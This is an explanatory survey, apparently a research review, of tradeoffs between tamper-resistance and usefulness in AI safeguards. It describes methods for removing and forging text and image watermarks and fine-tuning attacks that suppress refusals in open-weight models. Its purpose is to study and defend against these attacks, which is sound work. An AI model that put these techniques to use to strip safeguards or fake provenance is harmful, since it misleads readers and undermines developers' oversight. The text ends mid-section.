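# Tamper-resistance and usefulness in AI safety mechanisms: is there a general tradeoff?

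## What tamper-resistance and usefulness mean, and how they can conflict

A watermark for a generative AI model is a statistical signal, such as a slight bias in word choice, that the developer plants in the model's output so that a detection program can later recognise it. Some text watermarks don't reduce quality on average, because across all the secret keys the developer might have picked, the watermarked model writes the same mix of texts as the unwatermarked one. These watermarks tend to be removable. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) attacked one scheme of this kind and two others by repeatedly replacing short spans of text, keeping a replacement only if the text stayed as good. The average detection score for all three schemes fell below the usual threshold, and GPT-4, acting as judge, barely preferred the originals (by less than 0.09 on a scale where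 1 would mean a strong preference every time). A developer can respond with a heavier bias, which survives more editing but changes the model's writing more, and Zhang and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions no watermark can reliably resist removal. Do other protections on AI models also have to trade quality for durability? If so, is the loss of quality unavoidable, or only a limitation of today's methods?

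Tamper-resistance is how well a protection survives deliberate attempts to remove or bypass it. Researchers who study downloadable models often use "tampering" more narrowly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for attacking such models, defines it as changing a model's weights or its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. "Weight tampering" is a clearer name for that. Usefulness is what legitimate users get from the model, and it has several parts that can change independently.

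### The protections

A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a relatively short program that runs them. Training sets the weights in small steps. In each step, an algorithm runs the model on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions fit slightly better. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, usually to adapt the pretrained model to a task. Fine-tuning on medical notes makes a model better at working with them, but fine-tuning on a few examples of compliance with harmful requests can be enough to suppress its refusals.

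Signed provenance labels have much the same purpose as watermarks. They sit in a file's metadata, record where the file came from, and carry a cryptographic signature that exposes any alteration of the record. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen prompts and answers. Unlearning targets knowledge rather than behaviour. For example, a developer might train a finished model to suppress what it knows about pathogens. Attackers try to undo this by relearning, which is further training, often on little data, to recover the suppressed knowledge.

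An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify. Open-weight safeguards are training methods meant to make such a model hard to retrain for harmful use. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on texts about biological threats. But much of the dangerous material is dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm, as with the virology that both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme would want.

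### Three threat models

A claim that a protection resists tampering means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see and change and what resources they have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes black-box attackers, who can do little more than query a system, from white-box attackers, who know everything about it. A range of gray-box cases lies between them. Three situations cover most cases for the protections above.

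In output editing, the attacker has a finished text, image or recording and can alter it. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023) gives the example of a student with a machine-written essay. The student can submit any version that would earn the same grade and that the detector no longer flags, even if it isn't a faithful paraphrase.

In a prompting attack, the model runs on the developer's servers, and the attacker can send it any input and read the reply. The developer can still log requests, ban accounts and patch a weakness after someone finds it. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface. This gives an attacker some of the abilities they would have with the weights, but the developer can monitor how they use them.

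An attacker with weight access has the whole model on their own machine. They can fine-tune it, alter its activations or delete any code around it, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copy. Developers grant this access deliberately when they release a model's weights openly. An attacker could also get it by stealing a closed model's weights, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no publicly documented case as of December 2025.

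How well a filter resists tampering depends on the attacker's access to the model. On a hosted model, an attacker has to word a harmful request to get past the filter, then get the answer past it too. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. If the same attacker has the weights, the filter gives no protection, because it is a separate program that they can choose not to run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call disabling such filters "trivial", and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about guard models, its term for models that screen prompts and responses. Watermarks that depend on a special procedure for choosing each word fail in the same way, because a user who runs the model can use the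 ordinary procedure instead.

The attacker's resources also matter, and the usual practice of measuring them in fine-tuning steps can make a defense look stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that running thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A protection can succeed without being unremovable if removing it destroys what the attacker wanted. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its ability, allowing a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. When they tuned one attack purely to maximise compliance with harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's score on that test fell from 59% to 18%, so the model would agree to any request but could give little useful help. The same condition applies to watermark removal, since a student who removes the watermark from an essay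 still needs the essay to be usable.

### Five kinds of usefulness

Output quality is how good the model's ordinary answers, images or recordings are. Any reduction in quality from a watermark would show up here. Capability is what the model can do at its best, and researchers usually measure it with tests such as MMLU-Pro. WMDP-Bio uses multiple-choice biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Developers who use unlearning want to lower the model's WMDP-Bio score without changing its MMLU-Pro score.

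Accepted requests are the harmless ones that the system answers. Over-refusal means declining or blocking a harmless request. For a filter or a watermark detector, the corresponding measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless or unmarked items that it wrongly flags. Even at a rate of 1%, a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day rejects a hundred thousand of them.

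Freedom to fine-tune matters most for open-weight models. People download these models to adapt them, for instance to minority languages or legal drafting, and a safeguard that blocks harmful retraining may also hinder this. The last kind is compute overhead, the extra processing that a protection needs. Filters need it on every request, while filtering training data needs it only once, before the model is trained.

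A single benchmark will not measure all of this. MMLU-Pro is a fair gauge of general damage. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering cut MMLU-Pro scores by 10% or more, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79–89% of cases. But MMLU-Pro doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, or test whether the model can still be fine-tuned.

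### Four possible findings

Suppose that, under a fixed threat model, R is the strength of attack that a protection withstands and L is the usefulness lost by adding it. Evidence that tamper-resistance conflicts with usefulness can take four forms, which differ greatly in what they rule out.

An impossibility result is a proof that, under stated premises, no scheme can reach the desired R, whatever is given up for it. Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem of this type. Changing the premises might make that R reachable.

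To show that a tradeoff is necessary, one must prove that L ≥ c(R) for every possible scheme, where L is the usefulness lost, R is the protection provided, and c is a positive function that grows with R. For example, suppose a biosecurity researcher and a would-be attacker type exactly the same question into a chatbot, and the filter's only input is the text. The filter must block both with the same probability, so stopping 90% of attackers who use that wording means stopping 90% of the researchers who use it, however good the classifier is. A developer who also verifies customers' identities can treat the two people differently, so the argument no longer applies.

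A method-dependent tradeoff is one that researchers have observed with present methods and that a better method could reduce. Here L is a measurement of one or more existing schemes and doesn't cover schemes that nobody has built. Most of the evidence on AI protections is of this kind. Vassilev and colleagues note that people in the field tend to adopt defences because they appear to work, not because anyone has proved them secure. Similarly, researchers have observed these tradeoffs but have not proved that they are necessary, although repeated failure to avoid one is some reason to suspect that it is.

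A safety mechanism can make a model less useful in ways that the usual benchmark does not measure. For example, a developer might make a model unlearn virology and report an unchanged MMLU-Pro score, even though the model has become a worse assistant for vaccine researchers. Finding such a loss does not show whether a better method could avoid it.

### Moving along the frontier and moving it

The Pareto frontier is the set of options for which no other option does better on one goal without doing worse on another. A hypothetical example with two filters illustrates this.

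| Option | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter, lenient setting | 70% | 2% |
| Old filter, strict setting | 90% | 8% |
| New filter | 90% | 2% |

While only the old filter exists, both of its settings are on the frontier. Tightening it from lenient to strict is a move along the frontier that raises protection by 20 points and over-refusal by 6. The new filter moves the frontier outward because it matches the strict setting on protection and the lenient one on refusals, which leaves no reason to use either old setting. The old filter has to refuse 8% of harmless requests to block 90% of attacks, and a developer who had seen only the first two rows might have mistaken this for a limit on all filters.

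Many real comparisons are less clear-cut. If the new filter had blocked 95% and refused 12%, it would be better on one measure and worse on the other, and the table alone would not be enough to judge whether it was an improvement. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring all the relevant properties of any new defence together and plotting them against each other, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another.

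Hossain and colleagues modestly improved the tradeoff between tamper-resistance and usefulness against weak attacks, but hardly at all against strong ones. They took two existing methods for hardening models against fine-tuning and searched for better settings than the defaults on three models. In five of the six combinations of method and model, the tuned version lost less capability than the default. With one method, Booster, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro instead of 14. Tuning also generally reduced the harm that a weak attack (at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data) could extract. Under a full-strength attack, every version still failed, scoring at least 0.82 on StrongREJECT, which measures how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

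### The price of a protection and the price of its robustness

Having a protection at all is one cost. Making it withstand attack is another, and the two are easy to confuse.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with ordinary safety training, scores about 45% on MMLU-Pro in tests by Hossain and colleagues. A version hardened with TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to teach the model to withstand them, scores about 18%. About 8 points of this 27-point drop come from answers in the wrong format, and the rest come from wrong answers. The hardening added rather little robustness, as the worst harmfulness score that any attack achieved fell from 0.88 to 0.76. The drop doesn't include any loss of usefulness from refusal training, because the original model's 45% already reflects that loss. Measuring it would require a comparison with the same model trained without the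 refusals.

Another version of the same model, hardened with a method called CRL, stayed at 45%, so it lost no usefulness. Its worst score under attack was 0.87, which means the hardening added almost no tamper-resistance.

Many of the figures people cite for lost usefulness measure only the loss from having a protection, not any further loss from making it tamper-resistant. Zhang and colleagues removed a watermark that causes no loss of quality on average. A filter's refusal rate on everyday traffic measures the loss at its current strictness, but a filter strict enough to stop a determined attacker may refuse far more. With filtered training data, there may be no further loss to measure, because leaving the material out provides both the protection and its tamper-resistance. For the other mechanisms, a small loss of usefulness is evidence against a conflict only if someone attacked the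 same version of the system on which they measured the loss.

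## Why a watermark that survives editing is so hard to build

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark alters that draw. In KGW, a 2023 scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then raises the odds of the green tokens. The lists change from position to position, so the text doesn't obviously favour any one word. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

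Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each position, and the scheme multiplies the odds of green tokens by 7.4 (the effect of adding 2 to a token's raw score). If the model is torn evenly between "big", which is green, and "large", which is red, it now picks "big" 88% of the time. A person who knows nothing of the lists will use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200, give or take 7. The detector computes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would give:

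z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text. A marked text with 144 green tokens scores 44/7.07, or about 6.2. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score that high by chance. A common threshold is 1.645, which wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. In this example, a text crosses it at 112 green tokens.

The scheme only works well if the model has a real choice of words. If the model is 99% sure that the next word is "Paris", and "Paris" is red while the alternatives are green, the same boost raises the chance of a wrong word from 1% to about 7%. Entropy, the usual measure of this freedom, is high when many continuations are plausible and zero when there is only one. Translation leaves little freedom. In *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks*, Sato, Takezawa and colleagues (2023) found that KGW cut a model's English-to-German BLEU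 score, which measures agreement with human translations, from 36.4 to 5.2. A variant that controls the number of green words more precisely scored 32.7, so most of that loss came from KGW's method.

*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) explains that making each list depend on more of the preceding tokens hides the pattern better but makes the mark easier to break. To bring the 144 green tokens down to 111, an attacker has to randomise about three quarters of the positions. If the list never changes, as in a variant called Unigram, this takes about 150 random word replacements. If each list depends on the previous four tokens, every replacement also randomises the next four positions, so about 48 scattered replacements are enough. But someone who collects enough text marked with Unigram can work out the list, and could then forge the mark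 as well as remove it.

### Strong and weak watermarks

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the output's quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to at most a tenth of the words.

Sato and colleagues built a weak watermark that replaces every ordinary space with a different Unicode space that looks the same on screen. It has no effect on BLEU and survives copying and pasting, but a single find-and-replace removes it. Weak watermarks can still help developers keep machine-written text out of training data or trace exact copies of a text, and they make cheating less convenient. Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem is about strong watermarks, don't dispute any of this.

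### The proof

The proof starts from a prompt x and a quality function Q, which gives each possible answer y a score between 0 and 1. The attacker has one watermarked answer and wants an unmarked one that scores at least as high. As with the student's essay, the new answer doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original.

The theorem requires the detector to have a low false positive rate, which Zhang and colleagues write as ε_pos. For any answer written without knowledge of the key, the probability that the detector flags it under a randomly drawn key must be at most ε_pos. Without this condition, a watermark whose detector flagged everything would count as perfectly robust.

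The attacker also needs a quality oracle, a way to tell whether a candidate answer is at least as good as the original. This could be a small model trained to rate text, or the watermarked model itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is generally no harder than writing one, so an attacker may be able to judge an answer they couldn't have written.

Finally, the attacker needs a perturbation oracle, which makes a random change to an answer. It can be as simple as deleting six words and having a small model fill the gap. The change may often spoil the text, as long as the chance of preserving quality stays above some fixed positive number, ε_pert. But a long enough sequence of changes must be able to lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one, and it must not get stuck in a fixed cycle.

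With these tools, the attacker takes a random walk. They make a change, keep it if it passes the quality oracle, discard it otherwise, and repeat. As with shuffling a deck of cards, traces of the starting point remain after a few steps but disappear after enough of them. The probability of being at any particular answer then no longer depends on the starting answer. Mathematicians call these long-run probabilities the stationary distribution, and the number of steps needed to get close to it the mixing time.

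The watermark was in the starting answer, and no step of the walk depended on the key. The final answer is therefore effectively chosen without knowledge of the key, and the detector flags it with probability at most ε_pos. If the walk stops within a small distance ε_dist of the stationary distribution, the attacker succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist).

The simplest formal version of the theorem guarantees only about half of that, or a success rate of about 45% when the false positive rate (ε_pos) is 10%. The guarantee is weaker because this version assumes the good answers are connected only down to a median level of quality, and a watermarked answer may start below that level. If the connections extend to lower-quality answers too, the guarantee approaches 1 − ε_pos, or 90% in this example.

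The proof doesn't depend on how the watermark works. It holds even if the developer keeps the detector secret, gives it access to the prompt, and changes the model's weights in any way. But the number of steps grows with the mixing time, and the theorem doesn't establish how long the mixing time is for real essays.

### The attack on three text schemes

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on news stories of about 200 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model. They used a weaker model, T5-XL, to propose the replacements, and a reward model (trained to predict which answers people prefer), supplemented by GPT-3.5, to judge them. Of the three watermarks they attacked, only EXP causes no loss of quality on average.

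| Scheme | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

GPT-4 compared each attacked text with its original, so the originals have no separate quality score. A score of 0 means strong preferences for the original and for the attacked text balanced out. T5-XL could not have written stories as good as Llama's on its own. When it tried, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version in all 40 cases.

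Two caveats apply to these numbers. The KGW average ended barely under the threshold of 1.645, so some individual texts probably remained above it. However, a teacher who screens thousands of essays would need a false positive rate far below 5%, and therefore a higher threshold. The preference score also counted only strong preferences, so it would still have been 0 if GPT-4 had found every attacked text slightly worse.

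### Do the premises hold?

Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a request for the solution to a set of linear equations in a fixed format. The attacker then has no other good answer to switch to, but the developer can't embed a watermark either, because watermarking requires choosing among good answers. The assumption that an attacker can find other good answers therefore fails mostly where there is no watermark to remove.

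The stronger objections concern essays and stories. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the walk mixes, meaning that its result no longer depends on the starting text. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them for up to 1,000 steps, and had language models judge which answer the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the models could only have guessed. The models identified the right origin in all 4,555 tests, though a few hard cases needed a stronger model.

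So the walks had not mixed, and the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The watermark could still have been removed, because KGW marks only the wording, and a story can keep its plot and characters while nearly all of its wording changes. In the same experiments, replacing one sentence at a time removed a watermark called SIR from 75% of texts, even though their origin remained recognisable. Mixing is enough to remove a watermark, but an attacker may succeed well before the walk mixes.

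Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can always lead from one good answer to another without passing through bad ones. They imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* this way, where many of the stories in between would be incoherent. An attacker who rejects every incoherent version may never get beyond the group of good answers they started in. Making larger edits or accepting a temporary drop in quality could get them out. But they don't need to reach every other group if their own contains a text without the watermark.

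Their most damaging evidence concerns the quality oracle. They collected human judgements of 795 edited texts and checked how well automated judges agreed with them. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 77%. Such errors accumulate over hundreds of edits. The attack removed the watermark 26% of the time, averaged over three watermarks and seven ways of editing. People judged about 60% of those results worse than the originals, so the attack removed the watermark without lowering quality only about 10% of the time.

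The average understates the threat because an attacker can choose the method that works best. The table shows the most successful method for each watermark, counting only results that people judged at least as good as the original.

| Watermark | Best method | Mark removed | Removed without loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Paraphrasing the whole document | 45% | 18% |
| KGW | Replacing short spans | 32% | 23% |
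| SIR | Paraphrasing single sentences | 75% | 49% |

These rates are too low for an attacker who needs every text to pass, but too high for a school to rely on the detector. They come from small samples, with at most 20 reviewed texts per combination and ten volunteer reviewers. A student can also act as the quality oracle by reading the result and rejecting a spoiled paragraph that an automated judge would have let through.

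### Why better models favour the attacker

Zhang and colleagues expected their premises to become easier to satisfy as models improve. A better model makes a better judge and a better editor, but it doesn't make a watermark easier to embed. Edelman and colleagues add that the attacker can use the watermarked model itself as the judge. This is possible because a watermark needs an answer that could be worded in many ways, and a judge only has to answer yes or no.

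In a more extreme thought experiment, a prompt has N good answers, and the attacker asks for one with a particular numerical fingerprint, chosen so that on average only one of the N will have it. A model that could do this would have no choice of answers left, so it couldn't add a watermark. No model could do this in 2023, and it may never be practical, since the model would have to find the one answer that fits among N, which can be astronomically large. Milder versions seem more realistic, because every extra demand in a prompt leaves fewer ways to meet it.

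Harel-Canada and colleagues dispute the starting point. They argue that language models learn to produce plausible text, and may be worse at judging quality than at writing. Their data support this for the judges they tested, none of which is newer than early 2025. They accept that cheap reasoning models could become accurate enough judges to sustain the attack. Improving models also help attackers more directly, because someone with an unwatermarked model that writes as well as the watermarked one doesn't need to remove a watermark.

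### Would lower quality buy strong robustness?

Under the premises of Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem, a developer can't achieve strong robustness by using a heavier watermark, however much writing quality they sacrifice. The attacker only has to match the quality of the text they were given. If the watermark has reduced an essay from an A to a B, any unmarked B essay will do, and there are more of those than A essays.

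The developer can instead accept more false positives. Once the attacker's random walk has mixed, the detector flags the attacker's text at the same rate as equally good texts that never had a watermark. For the watermark to survive 90% of attacks, the detector would have to flag 90% of those unwatermarked texts. Robustness therefore necessarily trades off against the false positive rate, and a detector with this many false positives would be useless.

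Sato and colleagues appear to offer a way around their own impossibility theorem. The theorem assumes that the watermark barely changes the meaning of the text, and they give a counterexample showing that it fails without this assumption. The counterexample has two prompts and three possible answers. Answer 1 suits only the first prompt, answer 2 only the second, and answer 3 both. The unmarked model gives answers 1 and 2, while the watermarked model always gives answer 3. Someone who sees only answer 3 can't tell whether answer 1 or answer 2 would be an acceptable replacement, so they can't safely erase the mark. Sato and colleagues conclude that a watermark meant to be unbreakable should change what the answer says, and they suggest essays as a promising case.

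The counterexample works because the eraser doesn't know the prompt. A student who typed in the prompt can switch to the other suitable answer. The example also involves no loss of quality, since answer 3 is as good as the others. It shows that a mark in the content can defeat an attacker who only rewords the text, but the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' theorem can also change the content.

### What robustness costs when editing is limited

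Making a weak watermark survive more editing means changing the writing more or requiring a longer text. In the earlier example, the marked text had 44 more green tokens than chance would give. If an attacker replaces half of the words at random and each replacement affects only its own position, the excess falls to 22 and the z-score falls from 6.2 to 3.1. The developer could get back to 6.2 by doubling the bias towards green words, which changes the writing more, or by keeping the same bias and requiring a text four times as long. *Catch-22* shows that, in general, for schemes that mark individual tokens, the statistical evidence available to the detector shrinks quadratically with the rate of editing.

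Paraphrasing is a harder case, because it can change almost every word while keeping the meaning. Falahati and Golab, in *Fragile by Design* (2025), model it as a game between the developer and the attacker, and prove that, under idealised conditions, no watermark can be both robust to paraphrasing and imperceptible. Intuitively, a perfect paraphraser can erase any watermark that lies only in the wording, so one that survives must lie in the meaning, where it may be noticeable. Their ε-δ framework measures this tradeoff, with ε for robustness and δ for how far the watermark distorts the meaning. They also find that watermarks remain fragile against imperfect paraphrasers.

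This appears to be the tradeoff missing from Zhang and colleagues' proof, but it applies only to a restricted attacker. Marking the meaning of a text makes the watermark more robust only if the attacker wants to preserve that meaning. That is a reasonable assumption about someone laundering a particular news report, but less so about a student who needs any passable essay.

Designers of recent schemes have largely accepted these limits. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) treats it as settled that a watermark cannot survive unlimited rewriting. *CORE-BREW* (2026), a scheme that hides a short message in the text, is designed to withstand only moderate edits. It skips positions where the model has little choice of words, which protects quality but may mean that a longer text is needed to detect the mark.

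### Watermarks that leave quality unchanged

A watermark doesn't have to reduce the quality of a model's text. *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors* (2025) derives the minimum change a watermark must make to a model's output to achieve given false positive and false negative rates. For any one key, some change is unavoidable, because a detector can't tell watermarked texts from unwatermarked ones if the two sets are identical. But the change can be unnoticeable to anyone without the key.

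Cryptographers call a watermark undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell marked output from unmarked output, even after seeing many examples. This rules out any loss of quality that an efficient test could measure. Christ, Gunn and Zamir built the first undetectable watermark for text. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) explains that this mark survives only if a large block of the text remains unchanged.

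Christ and Gunn then used pseudorandom codes to make undetectable watermarks more robust to editing. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so the receiver can recover it even if some symbols change. A pseudorandom code does this too, but its codewords look random to anyone without the key.

The program embeds a codeword by using the codeword's bits in place of some of the randomness it needs to choose words. Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 75% and "large" 25%. If the next bit is 1, the program writes "big". If the bit is 0, it flips a fair coin between the two words. Since the bits look random, "big" still appears 75% of the time, but the word matches the bit three times out of four. When the model is certain of the next word, the bit has no influence, and the word matches it only half the time, as it would by chance. The detector reads the words back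 as bits and checks whether they are close to a codeword.

Marks of this kind can survive random replacement of just under half of the symbols, given a standard cryptographic assumption and enough choice in the model's output. Mazor and colleagues relaxed the second condition. Their scheme tolerates the same rate of random replacement but needs only a constant fraction of the tokens to have one bit of entropy, as much as a fair choice between two words. Earlier schemes with similar robustness needed more entropy per token as the vocabulary grew, unless they relied on strong assumptions about the model's output.

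But random replacement is much easier to survive than a deliberate attack. In the low-entropy setting, if an attacker chooses which words to insert, delete or replace, the watermark is guaranteed to survive only when the edits affect a small fraction of the text. An attacker can exceed that limit by asking the model to put an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis, which removes half of the tokens and leaves a good answer. Mazor and colleagues note that schemes like theirs can be adapted to resist this version of the attack, but it is unclear how to handle emojis at random positions.

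*CLUE-MARK* (Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena, 2024) presents an undetectable watermark for images that survives JPEG compression and small changes in brightness, but was not designed to withstand deliberate removal. The paper also proves that an undetectable watermark cannot be perfectly robust, and concludes that developers must choose between the two properties. The proof gives limited support for that conclusion because it assumes an attacker who can run the image generator again with a fresh key and submit the new picture, which the original detector must treat as unmarked. Such an attacker has no need to remove a watermark. Giving up undetectability would not make strong robustness possible either, since the theorem of Zhang and colleagues also applies to detectable watermarks.

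### How much of the signal can an attacker corrupt?

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a watermark made of a string of symbols from an alphabet of size q cannot reliably survive independent changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of those symbols. The limit is one half for bits, where q is 2, and three quarters for an alphabet of four symbols.

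Suppose the attacker replaces every bit with a fresh coin flip. This changes only about half of the bits, since the rest happen to keep their old values, but the result is a random string with no connection to the codeword. A detector with a low false positive rate must treat random strings as unmarked, including this one. The proof needs no quality oracle and no assumption about computing power. Tolerating more false positives doesn't solve the problem either, because even a detector that wrongly flags half of all random strings would miss about half of the attacked ones.

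Robustness is possible below the limit. Francati and colleagues describe a code in which the key is the codeword and the detector counts how many bits match. With 1,000 bits, an unrelated string matches about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. A marked string with 40% of its bits flipped still matches 600, far more than chance would produce. With 50% flipped, it matches 500, and the detector can't tell it from an unrelated string.

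How much editing a text watermark can survive depends on the number of plausible choices the model has at each step, which in ordinary prose is often small. The formula would allow a watermark to survive changes to nearly all of a text's tokens only if the model chose freely among its whole vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Mazor and colleagues give the example of a model that writes only "Zero" or "One", each with probability one half. By changing at most half of the words, an attacker can reach half of all possible sequences. If any of these are unmarked, the attacker can remove the mark; otherwise, the detector flags at least half of all random sequences.

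Francati and colleagues then looked for an edit that would push a real system to the limit, an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song. The watermark hides a pseudorandom codeword in the random noise from which Stable Diffusion generates a picture. Each bit of the codeword sets the sign of one of 16,384 noise values. The detector estimates the original noise from the picture and reads off the signs. The watermark survived blur, added noise and colour adjustments, which flipped at most 26% of the signs, and JPEG compression harsh enough to visibly damage the picture, which flipped 32%.

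Cropping 15 pixels from each edge and enlarging the picture to its original size flipped about half of the signs. The watermark never survived in more than a thousand trials, although the pictures looked almost the same. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because a crop shifts the whole picture instead of corrupting each sign independently. Most of the information may still be there but out of alignment, so a detector that tried to reverse the crop might recover it. The test is better evidence of a weakness in this detector than of a limit on all image watermarks.

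*On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) traces the weakness to the design that such schemes share. Converting a picture back to noise can turn a small difference between two pictures into a larger difference between their noise estimates. A developer could constrain the model to keep small differences small, but the model would then generate a narrower range of pictures. Each picture might look as good as before, so a test that rates images one at a time could miss this loss.

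## What provenance schemes cost in quality, forgery and lost labels

An attacker can remove a provenance mark from something a model produced, or forge one on something the model never produced. The two attacks hurt different people. A student who removes a watermark deceives a teacher, whereas someone who publishes a racist paragraph with a company's forged watermark damages the company. Designs that resist removal well are often vulnerable to forgery.

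### Why a durable mark is easy to forge

A robust watermark can still be detected after moderate editing, even if the edits reverse the text's meaning. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, call exploiting this property piggyback spoofing. In one example, Llama 2 7B wrote a watermarked passage about Alan Turing, the British scientist born in 1912. The attacker changed a few words to make Turing an American born in 1950, and the detection score stayed at 5.98.

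Their definition of robustness shows why this works. A watermark is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every text within ε edits of a watermarked original, the detector fails to detect the watermark with probability below δ. This covers malicious edits too, so a forger who stays within ε edits succeeds with probability above 1 − δ. A more robust watermark allows the forger more edits.

In the earlier example, a 200-token text had 144 green tokens. If each green list depends only on the preceding token, an attacker can insert about 50 words at scattered points before the z-score drops below 4, the threshold that Pang and colleagues used for KGW. In their experiments, they inserted toxic words at random positions in texts watermarked with KGW, Unigram or EXP, and in the median case could add more than 20% of the original length without losing the watermark. OpenAI's moderation model rated the original texts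 about 1% likely to break OpenAI's content rules, and the altered texts more than 80% likely at the median.

Those texts would have read like gibberish, so the researchers also asked GPT-4 to make each KGW text false by changing fewer than three words. About 94% of the results stayed above the threshold. Of 100 they checked by hand, 92 were fluent and wrong. The attack needs one query to the watermarked model and no knowledge of the key.

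This tradeoff is necessary, but it is between two kinds of tamper-resistance, not between tamper-resistance and usefulness. It holds for any mark that survives a given number of arbitrary edits. A mark tied to meaning might avoid it by surviving a complete rewording but breaking when someone changes a claim, even just by adding "not". Pang and colleagues excluded such schemes from their study.

They recommend pairing the robust watermark with a digital signature that any edit invalidates. A text that passes both checks is exactly what the model wrote. If only the watermark remains, the reader knows that the model was involved and that the text no longer matches a signed original, but not whether the change was harmless. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) similarly says that its mark can show that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether it wrote the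 text or only edited it heavily.

### Several keys

A forger who wants to mark text written from scratch must first work out the watermark's pattern from a large amount of marked output. A developer can make this harder by switching between several keys, so that no single pattern stands out.

Unfortunately, this helps the other kind of attacker. Suppose the unmarked model would choose "big" and "large" equally often. The watermarked model picks "big" 88% of the time under a key that makes "big" green and 12% of the time under a key that makes it red. An attacker who sends the same prompt many times sees the average, 50%, and can choose the next word from these averaged frequencies. Repeating this word by word produces text of normal quality with little or no watermark.

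In Pang and colleagues' tests on the KGW watermark, a forger with 2.2 million tokens of output succeeded 91% of the time against a single key. Using three keys cut this to 13%, but 36% of removal attacks then worked. With more than seven keys, forgery almost never succeeded, but removal succeeded more than 97% of the time. No number of keys protected well against both attacks, so Pang and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries each user can make. Undetectable watermarks built from pseudorandom codes don't need several keys to hide their pattern, so this conflict depends on the watermarking method.

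### Who may use the detector

A watermark is more useful if anyone can check for it, but an attacker can use a public detector to remove or forge the mark. To remove it, they consider the model's five most likely tokens at each position in the answer and favour those that lower the detection score. To forge it, they generate text with their own model and favour tokens that raise the score.

Pang and colleagues used a detector that returned exact scores to remove the watermark in 96–100% of cases and forge it in 85–98%, depending on the scheme. Both attacks took at most about three detector queries per token, or roughly 600 for a 200-token text.

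They then added random noise to the score, computed from a secret key and the text itself so that the same text always gets the same score. Otherwise, an attacker could repeat the query and average the noise away. For KGW, the noise reduced the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2% and the forgery success rate to zero. It worked less well against removal, because even nearly random choices among the candidates weaken the mark. A forger could also change several words between queries to make the signal stand out from the noise, but this would take many more queries.

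Providers can instead restrict the detector. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and for selected businesses, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Someone outside these groups who receives a suspicious letter can't check it. Tests of writing quality can't measure this loss, so it is a displaced cost.

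### Signed metadata

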